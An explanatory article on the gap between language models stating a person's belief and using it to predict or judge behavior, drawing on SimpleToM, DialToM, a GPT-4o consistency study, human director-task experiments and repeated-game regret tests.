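# Predicting mental states versus using them in language-model behavior

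## The difference between stating a belief and using it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to use these in reasoning. People use it when they guess what a stranger will do next or work out why a friend has misread a message. Large language models match people on many written tests of it. They do worse on tasks where they must state a belief and then use it to make a prediction, form a judgment or write a reply.

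*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 1,147 two-sentence stories with questions. In one story, Mary takes a can of potato chips off a supermarket shelf and heads for the checkout, but the chips inside are moldy. When asked whether Mary knows about the mold, a typical model correctly answers that she probably does not. When asked whether she will pay for the chips or report the mold, a model with the weakness that Gu and colleagues document answers that she will report it. If told that she paid and asked whether that was reasonable, the model answers that it was not. The last two answers treat Mary as if she could see the mold inside the can.

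The term "theory of mind" goes back to a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked whether chimpanzees have one. Bloom and German (2000) recount that commentators on the paper saw a flaw in the obvious test. Suppose some chocolate is in a basket, and a chimpanzee correctly predicts that someone will look for it there. This proves very little, because the chimpanzee could have noted where the chocolate is and ignored the person's mind.

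Psychologists therefore look for cases where a person's belief contradicts the facts. In the false-belief test, they ask what someone with such a belief will do. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a boy called Maxi, whose chocolate is in a blue cupboard but ends up in a green one while he is away. Maxi will look in the blue cupboard because he believes the chocolate is still there, but anyone who tracks only the chocolate will predict that he looks in the green one.

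In everyday life, false beliefs often arise from information asymmetry, where one person knows something that another does not. For example, the seller of a used laptop may know about a flaw that is hidden from the buyer. SimpleToM uses ten settings of this kind, including sealed food, second-hand goods and locked phones. Its stories avoid words such as "sees" and "notices", so a model has to infer from common sense what a character can know. Mary has never thought about mold, but she still holds a false belief because she assumes the chips are edible.

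### Two pairs of terms

Researchers have at least two sets of terms for the difference between knowing what someone believes and using that knowledge, and the two sets do not correspond.

Gu and colleagues take the distinction between explicit and applied theory of mind from developmental and clinical psychology. Explicit theory of mind is knowing another person's mental state, which a direct question tests. Applied theory of mind is using that knowledge to predict what the person will do or to judge what they did.

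Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) prefer the terms "literal" and "functional" theory of mind in *Position*, which calls most existing benchmarks broken. They define literal theory of mind as the ability to predict another agent's behavior, and treat beliefs and intentions as more abstract descriptions of that behavior. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own actions to the other agent, which they measure by how much reward an agent loses compared with the best possible play.

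So the question of whether Mary will pay counts as "applied" in one vocabulary and "literal" in the other. "Strong literal theory of mind" in one paper and "weak applied theory of mind" in another may describe the same skill. Two plainer terms avoid this confusion. A belief report is a model's answer when asked directly what a person knows or believes. Belief use is when that belief shapes the model's prediction, judgment or action.

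| Task | Explicit or applied | Literal or functional | Plain term |
|---|---|---|---|
| State whether Mary knows about the mold | explicit | literal | belief report |
| Predict whether she will pay | applied | literal | belief use |
| Judge whether paying was reasonable | applied | no counterpart | belief use |
| Decide whether to warn her | no counterpart | functional | belief use |

The simplest opponents in the games of Riemer and colleagues have no mistaken belief to track, only a habit, such as playing Rock every time in Rock, Paper, Scissors. The model can state that such an opponent will play Rock again, and this prediction takes the place of the belief report in Mary's story. The open question is whether the model's own move fits the prediction.

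Riemer and colleagues also insist that an agent can have either skill without the other. An agent might respond well to a partner without any explicit description of the partner's mind. Success at one skill is therefore only weak evidence of the other.

### The gap as a number

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, turn the distinction into a subtraction:

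report-use gap = accuracy on belief reports − accuracy on belief use

Their main example is Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. On SimpleToM it reported the character's knowledge correctly in 99.4% of stories but predicted the behavior correctly in only 28.9%, a gap of 70.5 percentage points. Its overall score, which also includes the judgment questions, was 51.5%. Each question has two possible answers, so the overall score is close to what guessing would yield, even though the knowledge score is far above that level and the behavior score well below it. On the behavior questions, the model consistently favored the answer that would be right if the character knew the hidden fact.

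Gu and colleagues gave the same questions to the same Llama model and got 88.1% and 38.5%, a gap of 49.6 points. Both teams found a large gap, but the figures depend on the measurement as well as the model, so neither is a fixed property of the model.

A gap near zero needs even more careful interpretation, because a model has no gap whether it scores 97% or 50% on both kinds of question. On OpenToM, another benchmark built from stories, Saxena and colleagues found gaps between −0.8 and 8.5 points for their three models, but the models' overall accuracy was only 35.6% to 42.5%. They therefore recommend reporting accuracy on each kind of question separately.

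A second difficulty is that OpenToM's "report" questions ask about a character's attitude, while its "use" questions require several steps of reasoning about beliefs. Subtracting one score from the other therefore compares two different mental states. The difference measures a report-use gap in the strict sense only when both questions depend on the same belief, as they do for Mary.

Even with matched questions, the formula subtracts one average from another, so it doesn't show how often a model gets the report right and the use wrong in the same story. Let *r* be the share of stories with a correct report and *u* the share with correct use. The share with a correct report but wrong use is at least *r* − *u* and at most the smaller of *r* and 1 − *u*. For Llama's behavior predictions in the Saxena study, that share is between 70.5% and 71.1%. For a model at 50% on both, the gap is zero, but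 the share could be anything from zero to one half. Gu and colleagues avoid this problem by recording which of the three questions a model fails first for each story.

### Why consistency needs its own test

If a shopper says that Mary doesn't know about the mold, nobody asks whether the shopper expects her to report it, because the first answer seems to settle the second. Riemer and colleagues trace the weakness of many benchmarks to this assumption. Psychologists developed the tests for people, whom we expect to reason consistently across questions about a situation, so a test of what a person can predict also serves as a test of what the person will take into account when acting.

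That inference fails for language models, and not only in theory of mind. Van Duijn and colleagues describe work by Mancoridis and others on "Potemkin understanding", named after the legendary villages that were all facade. Models in that work correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme but then failed to apply it, in ways that no person who could define it would.

Part of the reason is how a model runs. A bare language model holds information only in its weights, which training fixes, and in its context window, which is the text it is currently processing. Van Duijn and colleagues compare the context window to working memory. An evaluator who asks about Mary's knowledge in one prompt and about her behavior in another starts two separate runs. The second run receives the story and the new question but not the earlier "no", so the model has to work out Mary's ignorance again, this time without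 a question that points to it. If the evaluator asks both questions in one conversation, the earlier answer stays in the text, and the model can use it but won't necessarily do so.

This explains how the two answers can differ, but not why the second is so often wrong. Van Duijn and colleagues list three possible explanations. The model may lack the ability. It may have the ability but not use it unless something in the prompt calls for it. Or it may represent the belief internally without that representation affecting the choice of an action. They find some support for the second explanation, and suggest that models may use the relevant knowledge only when a text looks like a theory-of-mind problem, which a trip to the checkout does not.

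### The same failure in people

The contrast between language models and people can be overstated, because people can also infer what someone believes and then fail to use it. The psychologist Ian Apperly, whose 2018 article Gu and colleagues cite in support of their design, divides theory of mind into inferring what someone believes, storing the result, and using it. In Mary's case, a person has to work out that she cannot see into the can, remember this while attending to other things, and use it to predict what she will do. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) complain in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* that their field has studied whether people have such abilities and neglected how people perform with them.

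The best-known evidence of failure at the last stage comes from *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (Keysar, Lin and Barr, 2003). An adult participant sat across from a "director", who gave instructions for moving objects around a four-by-four grid. Covers hid some slots from the director but not from the participant. In a typical critical trial, both could see a cassette tape, but only the participant knew about a roll of tape in another slot. The director then asked the participant to move "the tape". Since the director did not know about the roll, the director could only have meant the cassette.

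Many participants reached for the roll anyway. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (Hawkins and Goodman, 2016) reports that in the original experiment, 71% of participants tried to move the hidden object at least once in four critical trials, and 46% did so at least twice. Participants made errors in 30% of all critical cases. In a control condition, the hidden object did not fit the instruction (such as a battery instead of the roll of tape), and nobody tried to move it. An earlier experiment by Keysar and colleagues (2000) found the same kind of mistake. It also found that listeners took longer to settle on the right object when they had first considered the hidden one.

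These participants are unlikely to have misjudged what the director knew. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* (2020) recounts several steps that Keysar and his co-authors took to make the director's ignorance obvious. Participants put the competing object into an opaque bag themselves and swapped roles with the director in practice rounds. In one variant, the director held a false belief about what the bag contained. None of this reduced the errors. If the errors came mainly from difficulty inferring the director's perspective, making it easier to infer should have reduced them, but the article cites work by Legg and colleagues in which it did not.

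Hawkins and Goodman suggest instead that listeners who pick the roll could be reasoning about the speaker, but assuming a more cooperative speaker than the script supplied. Speakers who know that they can't see some of the objects tend to be extra precise, and listeners expect them to be. A bare "the tape" breaks that expectation, and it may even describe the roll better than the cassette. To test this explanation, they ran the game online twice, first with the original scripted wording for the critical instructions and then with directors who chose their own words.

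| Attempts to move the hidden object | Original, 2003 | Scripted repeat | Unscripted repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who tried at least once | 71% | 93% | 61% |
| Participants who tried at least twice | 46% | 57% | 32% |
| Share of all critical cases | 30% | 43% | 24% |

Natural wording cut the errors considerably. Without the two hardest items, a pair of hairbrushes and a pair of erasers, the unscripted error rate fell further, from 24% to 10%. Rubio-Fernández (2017) disputes that the task is a reliable test of theory-of-mind use. *Adolescents are delayed at inferring complex social intentions in others* (2020), an eye-movement study, describes the accumulated results as strong evidence against the idea that adults start from their own viewpoint by default.

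The criticism narrows the human gap but does not eliminate it. When a director asked for "the hair brush" and two brushes fit, listeners could identify the right one from what the director could see, but many still chose the other. People do much better with SimpleToM's stories than in the director task, where they have to act on a spoken or typed request while a wrong object that also fits it is in plain view. Gu and colleagues collected human answers to 150 questions about 50 of the stories and found that accuracy was fairly steady across knowledge, behavior and judgment, with a far smaller drop than the models showed. The mold in Mary's story plays the same role as the hidden roll of tape, since it is a conspicuous fact that she cannot see. Many language models, unlike most human readers, fail to set the mold aside when they predict what Mary will do.

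## Predicting and judging what an uninformed person does

Every story in SimpleToM has the same structure as Mary's. The first sentence gives a fact that the character cannot know. The second describes the character's physical actions, such as picking up a can and walking to the cashier. The questions about awareness, behavior and judgment follow.

Gu and colleagues define the wrong answer to the behavior question as what the character would do with full access to the fact, even if they could learn it only by magic.

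### How Gu and colleagues built SimpleToM

The table gives an example and the number of stories for each of the ten kinds of situation.

| Situation | Example of the unknown fact | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Groceries | Poor storage has spoiled a carton of milk | 168 |
| Reused branded containers | A fast-food bag contains yogurt | 164 |
| Closed bags and boxes | A school bag contains a new toy | 142 |
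| Misleading premium labels | "Organic" fruit is ordinary fruit | 139 |
| Health products | A new drug has unreported side effects | 130 |
| Service businesses | A chef has not cleaned the wok for days | 119 |
| Second-hand sales | A fridge sometimes makes a loud noise | 99 |
| Unobserved wrongdoing | A student cheats on another floor | 87 |
| Locked devices and accounts | Someone forgot to pay a utility bill | 62 |
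| Covered parts of the body | Someone has a scar on the stomach | 37 |

Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) wrote 3,600 candidate stories, along with the right and wrong answers. They had to avoid giveaway words such as "secret" or "in fact" and choose a fact serious enough to change what an informed person would do. They also had to write a milder and a more drastic version of each fact. In the worked example, a bag of chips contains a dead cockroach, some mold or several fried rats.

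Three crowdworkers then checked each candidate story, and a single objection was enough to remove it. They looked for flaws such as an "unaware" action that an informed person might also take. Gu and colleagues hired only workers who had passed a trial round, which 19 of 100 did. About 32% of the stories remained.

This filter rules out the most obvious explanation for a model's wrong answer, which is that the story was unclear. The four models that wrote the stories also did badly when they later took the test. They could write what an uninformed person would do when told in the instructions that the person was uninformed, but they often chose the wrong answer when they had to work that out and apply it themselves.

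### The scores

Gu and colleagues tested 21 models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for ten of them, with the date of each model's release or version.

| Model | Awareness | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 98.3 | 64.4 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B (July 2024) | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
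| o1-preview (September 2024) | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (September 2024) | 91.8 | 22.1 | 49.3 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.5 preview (February 2025) | 97.0 | 67.8 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Almost every model does well on awareness, much worse on behavior and worse still on judgment. The two best overall scores belong to o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, both "reasoning" models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. But reasoning does not reliably help. The finished o1 scored 25 points lower on behavior than o1-preview, and raising its reasoning effort added only 1.4 points. GPT-5, which appeared almost a year after o1-preview, also scored about 20 points lower than it.

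These figures describe models from 2024 and 2025. Scores on this test have not risen steadily with general ability, so the figures are a poor guide to whether models from late 2026 would do better or worse.

### Why a score below half points to a systematic error

Random guessing on 1,147 two-option questions would almost always score between 47% and 53%. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on judgment, so reversing all its answers would give 84.7%. Not knowing the answers cannot produce such a low score, so something must be making the model favor the wrong option.

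Gu and colleagues' explanation is that the models fail to apply what they have inferred about the character's awareness. GPT-4o's written reasoning shows this in a story where Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake in it past her neighbor, who could either offer to help carry it or keep away and call animal control. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbor would call animal control. When told to think step by step, it wrote that the neighbor would put safety first "upon knowing or suspecting that the toolbox contains a venomous snake". The story gives the neighbor no reason to suspect anything, and even describes the snake as "hidden", a word that the writing instructions had banned.

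Some of the behavior errors could come from models favoring options that repeat the story's words. The wrong option often names the story's most eye-catching item, as in "report the moldy chips", while the instructions kept the right action out of the story. A model with this bias would score below half even if it did not treat Mary as informed. This bias cannot explain the judgment scores, because the options there are "reasonable" and "not reasonable" for every story. Most models score even lower on judgment than on behavior.

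Scores near 50% are harder to interpret, because they can come from guessing or from handling some situations well and others badly. The results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest guessing. It scored 54.6% on judgment, higher than most of the larger models. It got the behavior wrong and the judgment right in 33% of the stories, and did the reverse in 17%. Unrelated sets of behavior and judgment answers with the same respective accuracies would give 34% and 17%, so the model's judgments apparently had nothing to do with its own predictions.

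### How often a model contradicts itself

The averages alone are enough to show that models fail to use beliefs they have just reported correctly. For GPT-5, the minimum overlap between a correct belief report and a wrong prediction is

98.5% − 64.4% = 34.1%

or about 391 of the 1,147 stories. The true figure is at most 35.6%, the total share of behavior errors. Gu and colleagues also estimated how much the gap depends on the particular choice of stories. They redrew the set 10,000 times at random, with repeats allowed, and 95% of the resulting gaps fell between 31.4 and 36.8 points.

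The same reasoning applies to all three questions. GPT-5 must have answered both the awareness and behavior questions correctly in at least 98.5 + 64.4 − 100 = 62.9% of the stories, but it answered the judgment question correctly in only 40.0%. So in at least 62.9 − 40.0 = 22.9% of the stories, it said that the character did not know, predicted the right action, and then called that action unreasonable.

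| Model | Awareness right, behavior wrong (at least) | Awareness and behavior right, judgment wrong (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 33.9% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.1% | 29.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 40.0% |
| o1-preview | 11.5% | 20.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5 | 34.1% | 22.9% |

Claude 3 Opus is the extreme case. In more than half of the stories, it correctly predicted what an uninformed person would do and then condemned the person for doing it. DeepSeek-R1 may have contradicted itself this way far less often, but its rate was at least 5.3%.

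### Differences between situations

Accuracy varies widely between the ten situations. Models predict behavior best in the healthcare stories. In one, a sports therapist knows that a recovery cream contains a banned substance but praises it to an athlete to earn a commission. The correct prediction is that the athlete will buy the cream. Models tend to get such predictions right and then call the purchase unreasonable.

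Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made models more alert when a story involves health or drugs. This is doubtful, because extra caution about drugs should push a model toward the wrong answer, in which the athlete refuses the cream. The wording of the stories may matter more. The therapist story states that the therapist knows about the problem and profits from the sale, which makes it very clear that the athlete doesn't know, while nothing in Mary's story draws attention to who knows what.

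Three of the larger models judge behavior somewhat better, though still poorly, in stories about things inside containers. These stories resemble the "Smarties" test from developmental psychology, in which a child finds something other than candy in a candy tube and has to say what another person would expect to find. Descriptions of that test are common in training text, so a model may recognize the pattern. o1-preview scored nearly perfectly on all three questions for the branded containers and for healthcare. Anyone who had tested it only on those stories would have concluded that it had no report-use gap.

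### Every character is unaware

The correct answer to all 1,147 awareness questions is "no", so a program that always printed "no" would score 100% and beat every model in the table. A high awareness score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model inferred anything about Mary. The phrasing of the question may also make "no" more likely, since people seldom ask whether someone is aware of a fact unless they doubt that the person is.

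The result for Llama-3.2-1B makes this worry more serious. It is one of the smallest models tested, with about a billion parameters, yet it scored 91.8% on awareness, compared with 22.1% on behavior and chance level on judgment. A tendency to answer "no" would explain this pattern well. Not every model has that tendency, though, since the older GPT-3.5 answered only 36.5% of the awareness questions correctly.

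The other two questions have the same weakness. The correct prediction is always what an uninformed person would do, and the correct judgment is always "reasonable", so a model that tends to judge people's behavior as unreasonable would lose points regardless of what it predicted they knew.

Matching stories with informed characters would expose such habits. For example, Mary could see the mold through a clear lid, which would reverse all three correct answers. SimpleToM has no such controls. Gu and colleagues defend the choice with the old objection to Premack and Woodruff's chimpanzee test, that a true belief and the facts lead to the same prediction. This is a good reason to include false beliefs, but not to leave out true ones, which are useful as controls. Every story already comes with an action for a character who knows, which is half of the material needed.

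The overlap calculation is valid even without controls, and it shows that GPT-5 gave contradictory answers in hundreds of stories. It is unclear how many of its correct "no" answers came from working out what the character could know.

A study can avoid this problem by varying what the character knows, so that a model cannot succeed by always giving the same answer. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in this way and found that people were more sensitive than the models to what the character knew. People also attributed false beliefs more readily when a text said "John thinks" than when it said "John looks in the", and this effect was about as large in a typical model. SimpleToM's near-perfect awareness scores may therefore overstate how well models report beliefs in general.

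### What "reasonable" means

Paying for the moldy chips is reasonable given what Mary knew, though no one who knew about the mold would advise it. A model that answers "not reasonable" fails at theory of mind if it is treating Mary as if she knew about the mold, but not if it is giving its opinion of the outcome.

Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings on GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked whether it was "wrong" of Mary to pay, for instance, and replaced "not reasonable" with labels such as "irresponsible". None of the three models scored above 30% with any wording. This rules out an accident of phrasing, but the ambiguity remains, because "wrong" and "irresponsible" can also describe an act judged by the facts rather than by what Mary knew. A question such as "Given what Mary knew, was it reasonable to pay?" would be less ambiguous, but it would no longer measure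 whether the model considers her knowledge unprompted.

Some of the stories also make it hard to tell whether a model's judgment reflects a mistake about a character's mind. In one, William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, and a coworker who cannot see it invites him to a beach volleyball tournament. The judgment question says that the coworker expected William to accept enthusiastically and did not suggest seeing a doctor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that this expectation was unreasonable whether or not the coworker knew about the bite, because William could have had other reasons to decline. This answer may be harsh, but it is not obviously a mistake about the coworker's mind.

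Still, the ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of the failures. In the 22.9% of stories where GPT-5 predicted an action and then condemned it, it could, in principle, have been judging the outcome every time. But the behavior question is not ambiguous in this way, and GPT-5's answer to it contradicted its own awareness answer in a third of the stories. Models can also answer the judgment question as intended, since prompts that direct attention to the character's awareness raised three models' scores on it above 90%.

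People seem to take the question in the intended sense, since their accuracy in the human comparison held up far better on judgment than the models' did. However, with only 50 answers per type of question, an accuracy of around 90% has a margin of error of about eight points. The comparison also somewhat favors people, because the stories had already been filtered to remove any on which three human readers disagreed. This selection could explain a few points of the human advantage, but not the gap between people and Claude 3 Opus, which got fewer than one judgment in ten right.

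The distinction matters when someone assigns blame. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a woman packs her husband a lunch with supermarket carrots, not knowing that they carry a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, and he dies. A criminal court in a common-law country would ask both whether she did the act and whether she had a guilty mind. An AI system that reasoned like most of the models in the table would correctly say that she did not have a guilty mind if a lawyer asked it directly, but it might still find her at fault.

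### Forecasting a conversation from a mental state

In SimpleToM, a wrong prediction could mean that the model did not consider Mary's ignorance, or that it did and drew the wrong conclusion. One way to separate these explanations is to give the model the mental state and ask only for the consequence. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) did this with real conversations from three collections: counseling sessions, emotional support chats, and exchanges in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity.

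In the reading task, the model sees part of a conversation and picks the right description of one speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. In the forecasting task, the model sees descriptions of all six but no conversation, and picks which of four short dialogues the speaker would have next. One is the real transcript. GPT-4o wrote the other three, as well as the descriptions. Random guessing would score 25% on either task. After human checkers removed unclear items, 136 forecasting questions remained for counseling, 203 for emotional support and 184 for persuasion.

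Yadav and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives six of these models' lowest and highest scores across the three collections.

| Model | Reading the mental state | Forecasting the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 97.7–99.2% | 80.5–87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5–97.2% | 19.6–38.2% |
| GPT-5 | 93.5–95.3% | 14.7–16.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.7–98.8% | 10.3–11.8% |
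| Mistral 24B | 61.1–74.3% | 4.9–7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1–34.5% | 6.6–16.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro has the smallest average gap, about 15 points. Llama 3.1 8B has a smaller gap on the emotional support chats, but only because it can do neither task. Google withdrew the Gemini preview in March 2026, so nobody can now repeat the test on the same model.

Yadav and colleagues call the forecasting task a test of "functional" theory of mind, a term they credit to Riemer and colleagues. But the task tests "literal" theory of mind by Riemer and colleagues' definition, because the model does not choose a move of its own.

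Most of the scores are below the 25% that guessing would give, so here too something is drawing models to the wrong options. The way the test was built may explain this. In one counseling item, the client believes that drinking is risky but hard to avoid socially, and wants to fit in with friends at parties. In the real transcript, the counselor asks whether alcohol makes it easier to be with friends, and the client says, "I guess, I mean, since it's just there." In one of GPT-4o's versions, the counselor asks whether peer pressure makes it hard to say no, and the client agrees. A sensible reader could easily prefer GPT-4o's version because it matches the description more closely than what the client really said. In a persuasion item, the speaker likes a charity and intends to give it a dollar, but all four dialogues consist of friendly remarks about the charity's good work, so the description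 hardly favors one over another.

The human checkers had the same trouble. Their agreement was only 0.24 to 0.37 when identifying the real continuation, compared with 0.57 to 0.92 for the invented ones, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that traces of GPT-4o's style may remain in the options, but argue that the items are clear to specialists because a professional counselor answered all 20 questions in a sample correctly. A coauthor with experience of such dialogues got 16 right, as did Gemini 3 Pro. All 20 questions came from the counseling collection, so no expert checked the other two collections.

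Several follow-up experiments help to show what the models can and cannot do:

- When Yadav and colleagues replaced the invented dialogues with extracts from unrelated conversations, GPT-5 rose to between 62% and 95%. Matching the topic was enough to succeed on this version.
- When they added the full preceding conversation to the original task, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 27.9% to 65.0%. GPT-5 reached only 22.5%.
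- When they changed the mental states to contradict the original ones and offered "none of the above", Mistral 24B chose it correctly in at least 97% of cases.

A preference for GPT-4o's tidier dialogue would also explain GPT-5's failure with the full conversation, which they take as proof that GPT-5 lacks the underlying ability. In the last experiment, Mistral 24B detects an obvious clash between mental states and speech but does very badly when all the options roughly fit. This also counts against a general inability, because a model that made no connection between mental states and speech could not detect a clash between them.

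Gemini 3 Pro's success may not come entirely from reasoning about people. One of its published reasoning traces includes the remark that descriptions in datasets of this kind usually interpret the correct segment, and the model then looks for the segment that the description echoes. This inference is about how researchers build tests, and it would not help a counselor anticipate a client. Gemini's traces did help weaker models. Mistral 24B's score on the counseling items rose from 5.9% to 60% when given those traces, but only to 7% with GPT-5's. Yadav and colleagues had masked references to the answer options, but the traces still described which kind of dialogue to reject, so Mistral may have been following directions more than learning to forecast.

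DialToM therefore adds less support to SimpleToM's case than its very large gaps suggest. It does show that models can still predict incorrectly when the mental state is stated outright, and that at least one model from 2025 succeeded where the others failed.

### Whether GPT-4o connects beliefs and actions consistently

A person who understands how beliefs lead to actions can apply that understanding to shopping, films or anything else, and can also infer a belief from an action. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o for both abilities in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They checked whether its assumptions about people were consistent, not whether they were accurate.

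The researchers began with a character called Jason, who stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and Jason's beliefs about the contents may be false. He likes at least one of the fruits. Combining every possible content, belief and preference gave 243 situations. In each, the researchers recorded the probabilities GPT-4o gave to Jason opening the box and the basket. They compared its answers with a simple model of a rational person, who crosses the room only if the nearby box seems to contain nothing but a disliked fruit. They also made cruder versions of this model that ignored beliefs, desires or effort.

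GPT-4o's answers agreed best with the full model. This was a modest achievement because the correct prediction is "box" in 85% of the situations, but a rule that always predicts "box" matched GPT-4o's answers less well than the full model did. Judging by this test alone, GPT-4o appears to use beliefs properly.

Muchovej and colleagues then set the same problem at a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. The character has beliefs and preferences about them. Every fruit situation has an exact counterpart, with waiting in place of walking. The full model was again the best match, but agreement was lower, and the runner-up this time was a rule that ignored beliefs.

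They also checked whether GPT-4o's answers in one world predicted its answers in the other. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
| The beliefs, from the action and desires | 0.78 |
| The desires, from the action and beliefs | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | 0.39 |

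Beliefs carried over from one world to the other much better than actions did. SimpleToM found a similar pattern, in which models do well on beliefs but poorly on behavior, although here GPT-4o inferred the beliefs from actions rather than reporting them from a story.

The last test stayed within a single world and compared forward predictions with backward inferences. If someone's predictions come from a stable theory, Bayes' rule fixes what that person should infer from an action:

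P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) × P(m)

Here *m* is the mental state, *a* is the action and *n* stands for the other mental states. A mental state explains an action well to the extent that it was plausible to begin with and makes the action likely. GPT-4o's inferences did not follow from its own predictions in this way. Muchovej and colleagues then tried a more lenient test that did not assume Bayesian reasoning. They gave GPT-4o the mental state it had inferred from an action and checked whether it would now predict that action. In both worlds, it often failed to do so.

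The backward test is more persuasive because it compares GPT-4o only with itself. The comparison between worlds assumes that a 50-step walk and an 85-minute wait are interchangeable. Many people would cross a room for a better snack but would not wait an hour and a half for one at a festival, and Muchovej and colleagues report no human correlation to compare with 0.48. Correlation is also a poorer measure when most answers are the same, as they are when "box" is right 85% of the time.

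The conclusion in the title is based on one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the researchers queried in November of that year. They expected other models to perform similarly, because models often fail to infer cause and effect from patterns in text, but they did not test any. There is reason to be cautious about that expectation, since models differed widely on SimpleToM, and Gemini 3 Pro differed widely from the rest on DialToM.

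## Choosing a move after predicting the other player

A wrong prediction about Mary or Jason has no consequences for a model, but in a game it can lead the model to choose a bad move, because the best move depends on what the other player does. Riemer and colleagues tested both predicting and choosing in simple games that lasted many rounds.

### Prediction loss and regret

Suppose a partner makes the moves *a*₁, …, *a*_T over T rounds, and the model predicts *â*₁, …, *â*_T. Literal theory of mind then has a loss, which is lower for better predictions:

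prediction loss = D(φ(*a*₁, …, *a*_T), φ(*â*₁, …, *â*_T))

The function φ maps moves to whatever the researcher wants to compare, such as goals or beliefs, and D measures the distance between the two results. In the experiments, φ leaves the moves unchanged and D is the percentage of wrong predictions.

The measure of functional theory of mind is regret:

regret = Σ (*r*\*_t − *r*_t), summed over rounds t = 1 to T

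Here *r*_t is the reward the model received in round t, and *r*\*_t is the reward from the strategy that earns the most against this partner. Dividing the sum by T gives the regret per round.

The percentage of wrong predictions can't be compared directly with the number of points lost, so Riemer and colleagues also calculated the regret of an imaginary player who trusts the model's predictions and always makes the best reply to them. If the model's own regret is much higher than this player's, the model is failing to act on its predictions.

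### A partner who always plays rock

In Rock, Paper, Scissors, a win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner who always plays rock, paper earns 1 point every round. A player who picks evenly at random earns (1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0 points on average. That is 1 point per round less than paper earns, so the regret of random play is 1.0 per round. Always playing scissors loses 1 point every round, so its regret is 2.0 per round.

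The models in the experiment played 100 rounds against a partner that repeated one randomly chosen move. Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, predicted the partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret was 0.971, about the same as for random play. If it had acted on its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.048. A wrong prediction leads to either a tie, with a regret of 1, or a loss, with a regret of 2, so the 3.2% of predictions that were wrong are multiplied by an average of 1.5.

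| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

The learning program in the last row starts with no knowledge of the rules and keeps a small table of how much each move has earned. None of the Llama-2 or Mixtral models came close to its score. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones play. But they show that a language model can predict a partner almost perfectly and still play as if it had made no prediction.

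### The objection that random play is rational

The weakest models chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often. An even mix of moves by both players is the game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A player who mixes the moves evenly breaks even on average against any opponent, so one could argue that the models were playing correctly.

Riemer and colleagues accept this argument for a closed system in which every player is an AI agent. But language models mostly deal with people, and with other agents that play imperfectly. An equilibrium strategy guards against the worst possible opponent but gives up gains available against the actual one. Riemer and colleagues also concede that people will want a model to adapt to them when it is a collaborator, but not when it is an adversary that would exploit them. They consider this a further reason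 to measure the skill.

The models' results in Battle of the Sexes, a cooperative game, are harder to excuse. The two players prefer different outings but would both rather go together than apart. If the partner always picks the same outing, the best reply is to pick it too, and the matching choices form an equilibrium. Mixtral correctly predicted 97.3% of such a partner's choices but still lost 2.055 points per round. It would have lost only 0.216 if it had acted on its predictions.

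### Telling the model what the partner will do

A model might play badly because it doesn't predict the other player's move while choosing its own. To test this, Riemer and colleagues put Mixtral's own prediction into the prompt before asking for its move in Rock, Paper, Scissors. The predictions were 92.0% accurate, so acting on them would have left Mixtral only 0.119 per round short of perfect play. It fell 0.643 short, compared with 0.881 under an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, so including the prediction helped but left most of the gap between Mixtral's play and what its predictions allowed.

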